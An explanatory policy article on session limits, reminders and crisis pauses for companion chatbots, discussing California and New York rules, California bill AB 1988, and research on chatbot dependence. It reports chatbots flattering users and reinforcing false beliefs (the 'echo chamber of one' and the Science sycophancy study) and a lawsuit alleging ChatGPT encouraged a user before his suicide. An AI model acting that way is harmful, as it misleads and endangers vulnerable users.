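Researchers have developed ways to measure the outcomes. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomized study of extended use that did not test limits, asked participants to rate statements from 1 to 5. The statements include problems that a limit might reduce, such as lost sleep or neglected tasks, and reactions that it might provoke, such as "anxiety or irritability when unable to access the chatbot". A trial of limits would need to track both, since a limit could reduce the time people spend with a chatbot while making them more anxious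 during that time.

There is some evidence that people struggle to cut down on AI use by themselves. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), dependence related to withdrawal rose by 18.35% in one group of participants (p = 0.016), and dependence related to a sense of failing to cut their time with AI rose by 18.33% in another (p = 0.040). The study measured many outcomes, and with enough of them, a few will fall below the usual 0.05 threshold by chance. The two groups also showed increases on different measures, so this is only weak evidence that people would benefit from outside limits.

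Session length may be the wrong thing to limit. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that how often people used a chatbot and how their use changed over time may indicate dependence better than session length. Someone who opens a chatbot 30 times a day for three minutes each time spends 90 minutes on it but never reaches California's session limit, its daily limit, or the two- and three-hour reminders. The study relied on self-reports. It also found that existing scales of AI dependence didn't match participants' own sense of being dependent, so researchers have yet to agree on what a limit should reduce.

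The closest evidence on time limits comes from phones, which are only an analogy for chatbots. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports a randomized experiment with about 2,000 American adults, some of whom could set daily time limits on their own apps. Over 12 weeks, the option to set limits reduced their use of social media, web browsers and YouTube by about 22 minutes a day, or roughly 16%.

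Those participants chose their own limits, so the result is better evidence about helping people who want to cut down than about imposing a limit on a teenager who doesn't. A social media feed is also easier to leave than a character who seems to know the user personally. Still, the experiment shows that limits can have an effect for months, even when people can set them as loosely as they like.

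Reminders are likely to do less than limits because the user can continue. They also appear rarely. At one turn a minute, a user would see New York's second notice, at three hours, after about 180 turns, while the typical chat in the public collections has no more than four. Their rarity may be acceptable if the people at risk are those who talk for three hours, but it makes any effect hard to detect in a company's overall figures.

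California's new law could provide better evidence. On services that verify age, the default limits should disappear when a user turns 18, so researchers could compare people just before and after that birthday. They would have to measure use across all chatbots, since a teenager who reaches the limit on one may open another.

### Interrupting a person in distress

Supporters of reminders and pauses argue that attachment builds during uninterrupted conversation. Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker, told Gothamist (*NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*) that people may know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as human anyway, and that a reminder interrupts this. The California committee's analysis cites researchers from Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London, who describe an "echo chamber of one" in which the chatbot reinforces a false belief and the user's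 replies then push it to agree even more. An hour's pause gives the user a chance to break this cycle by talking to friends, sleeping or returning to ordinary life, though the pause itself won't correct the belief.

Some of the deaths on the committee's list fit this argument better than others. The family of a 23-year-old Texas man alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT encouraged him during a four-hour conversation shortly before he died by suicide in July 2025. A one-hour limit would have interrupted that conversation, although California's applies by default only to children. A three-hour notice would have appeared once, near the end. Other cases involve months of conversations, which a limit on each session would have spread out but not prevented.

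A notice saying "this is AI" may also change little. The committee quotes research that found companion users often know full well that the chatbot isn't a person and still find the relationship meaningful. If so, they already know what New York's notice says. Harm also doesn't always require a long conversation. In a *Science* study that the committee cites, a single interaction with an overly agreeable chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and more convinced that they were right.

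The main objection to stronger limits is that they may cut off help when someone most needs it. According to the committee's analysis, users value companion chatbots because they are always available and listen without judgment, sometimes during illness or loss or when human support is hard to reach. To someone alone at night and thinking about suicide, a message that the daily allowance has run out could feel like rejection. The limit could also end the conversation before the chatbot has given them a crisis number. Anthropic's rule against ending chats with people at imminent risk reflects this concern.

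California considered a bill that tried to answer the objection. AB 1988, by Assemblymember Gail Pellerin, would have made a chatbot pause when a user repeatedly expressed an intent to harm themselves or someone else. In the original version, the pause lasted 20 minutes. The amended text in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) works as follows:

1. The first time the company's system detects such a statement, the chatbot acknowledges the user's distress, gives contact details for the 988 crisis line and warns that a second statement within 72 hours will start a pause.
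2. After a second statement, the chatbot stops replying and shows the crisis line again.
3. An employee or agent of the company reads the conversation and decides what to do next, which could mean ending the pause, closing the account or contacting the authorities.

The company couldn't describe the pause as a punishment or tell users how high their risk was. According to the bill's findings, crisis counseling research shows that pauses can reduce emotional intensity and impulsive behavior. That research concerns people in contact with a trained counselor, who can judge when to pause and what to say afterwards, so it doesn't show that silence from a chatbot would have the same effect.

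The amendment replaced one risk with another. A 20-minute pause ends at a known time, but nobody checks on the user before the chatbot resumes. Human review could catch an emergency, but the bill set no deadline for it, so the user might wait for hours. Pellerin canceled three Senate committee hearings on the bill in June 2026, and it was still in the Senate as of July 3, according to GovBuddy.

The warning may also lead some people to stop mentioning suicide but keep talking, because they have learned that mentioning it again will end the conversation. The chatbot would then lose the clearest sign that they were in danger, as would any system that relies on such statements to offer help or alert a parent.
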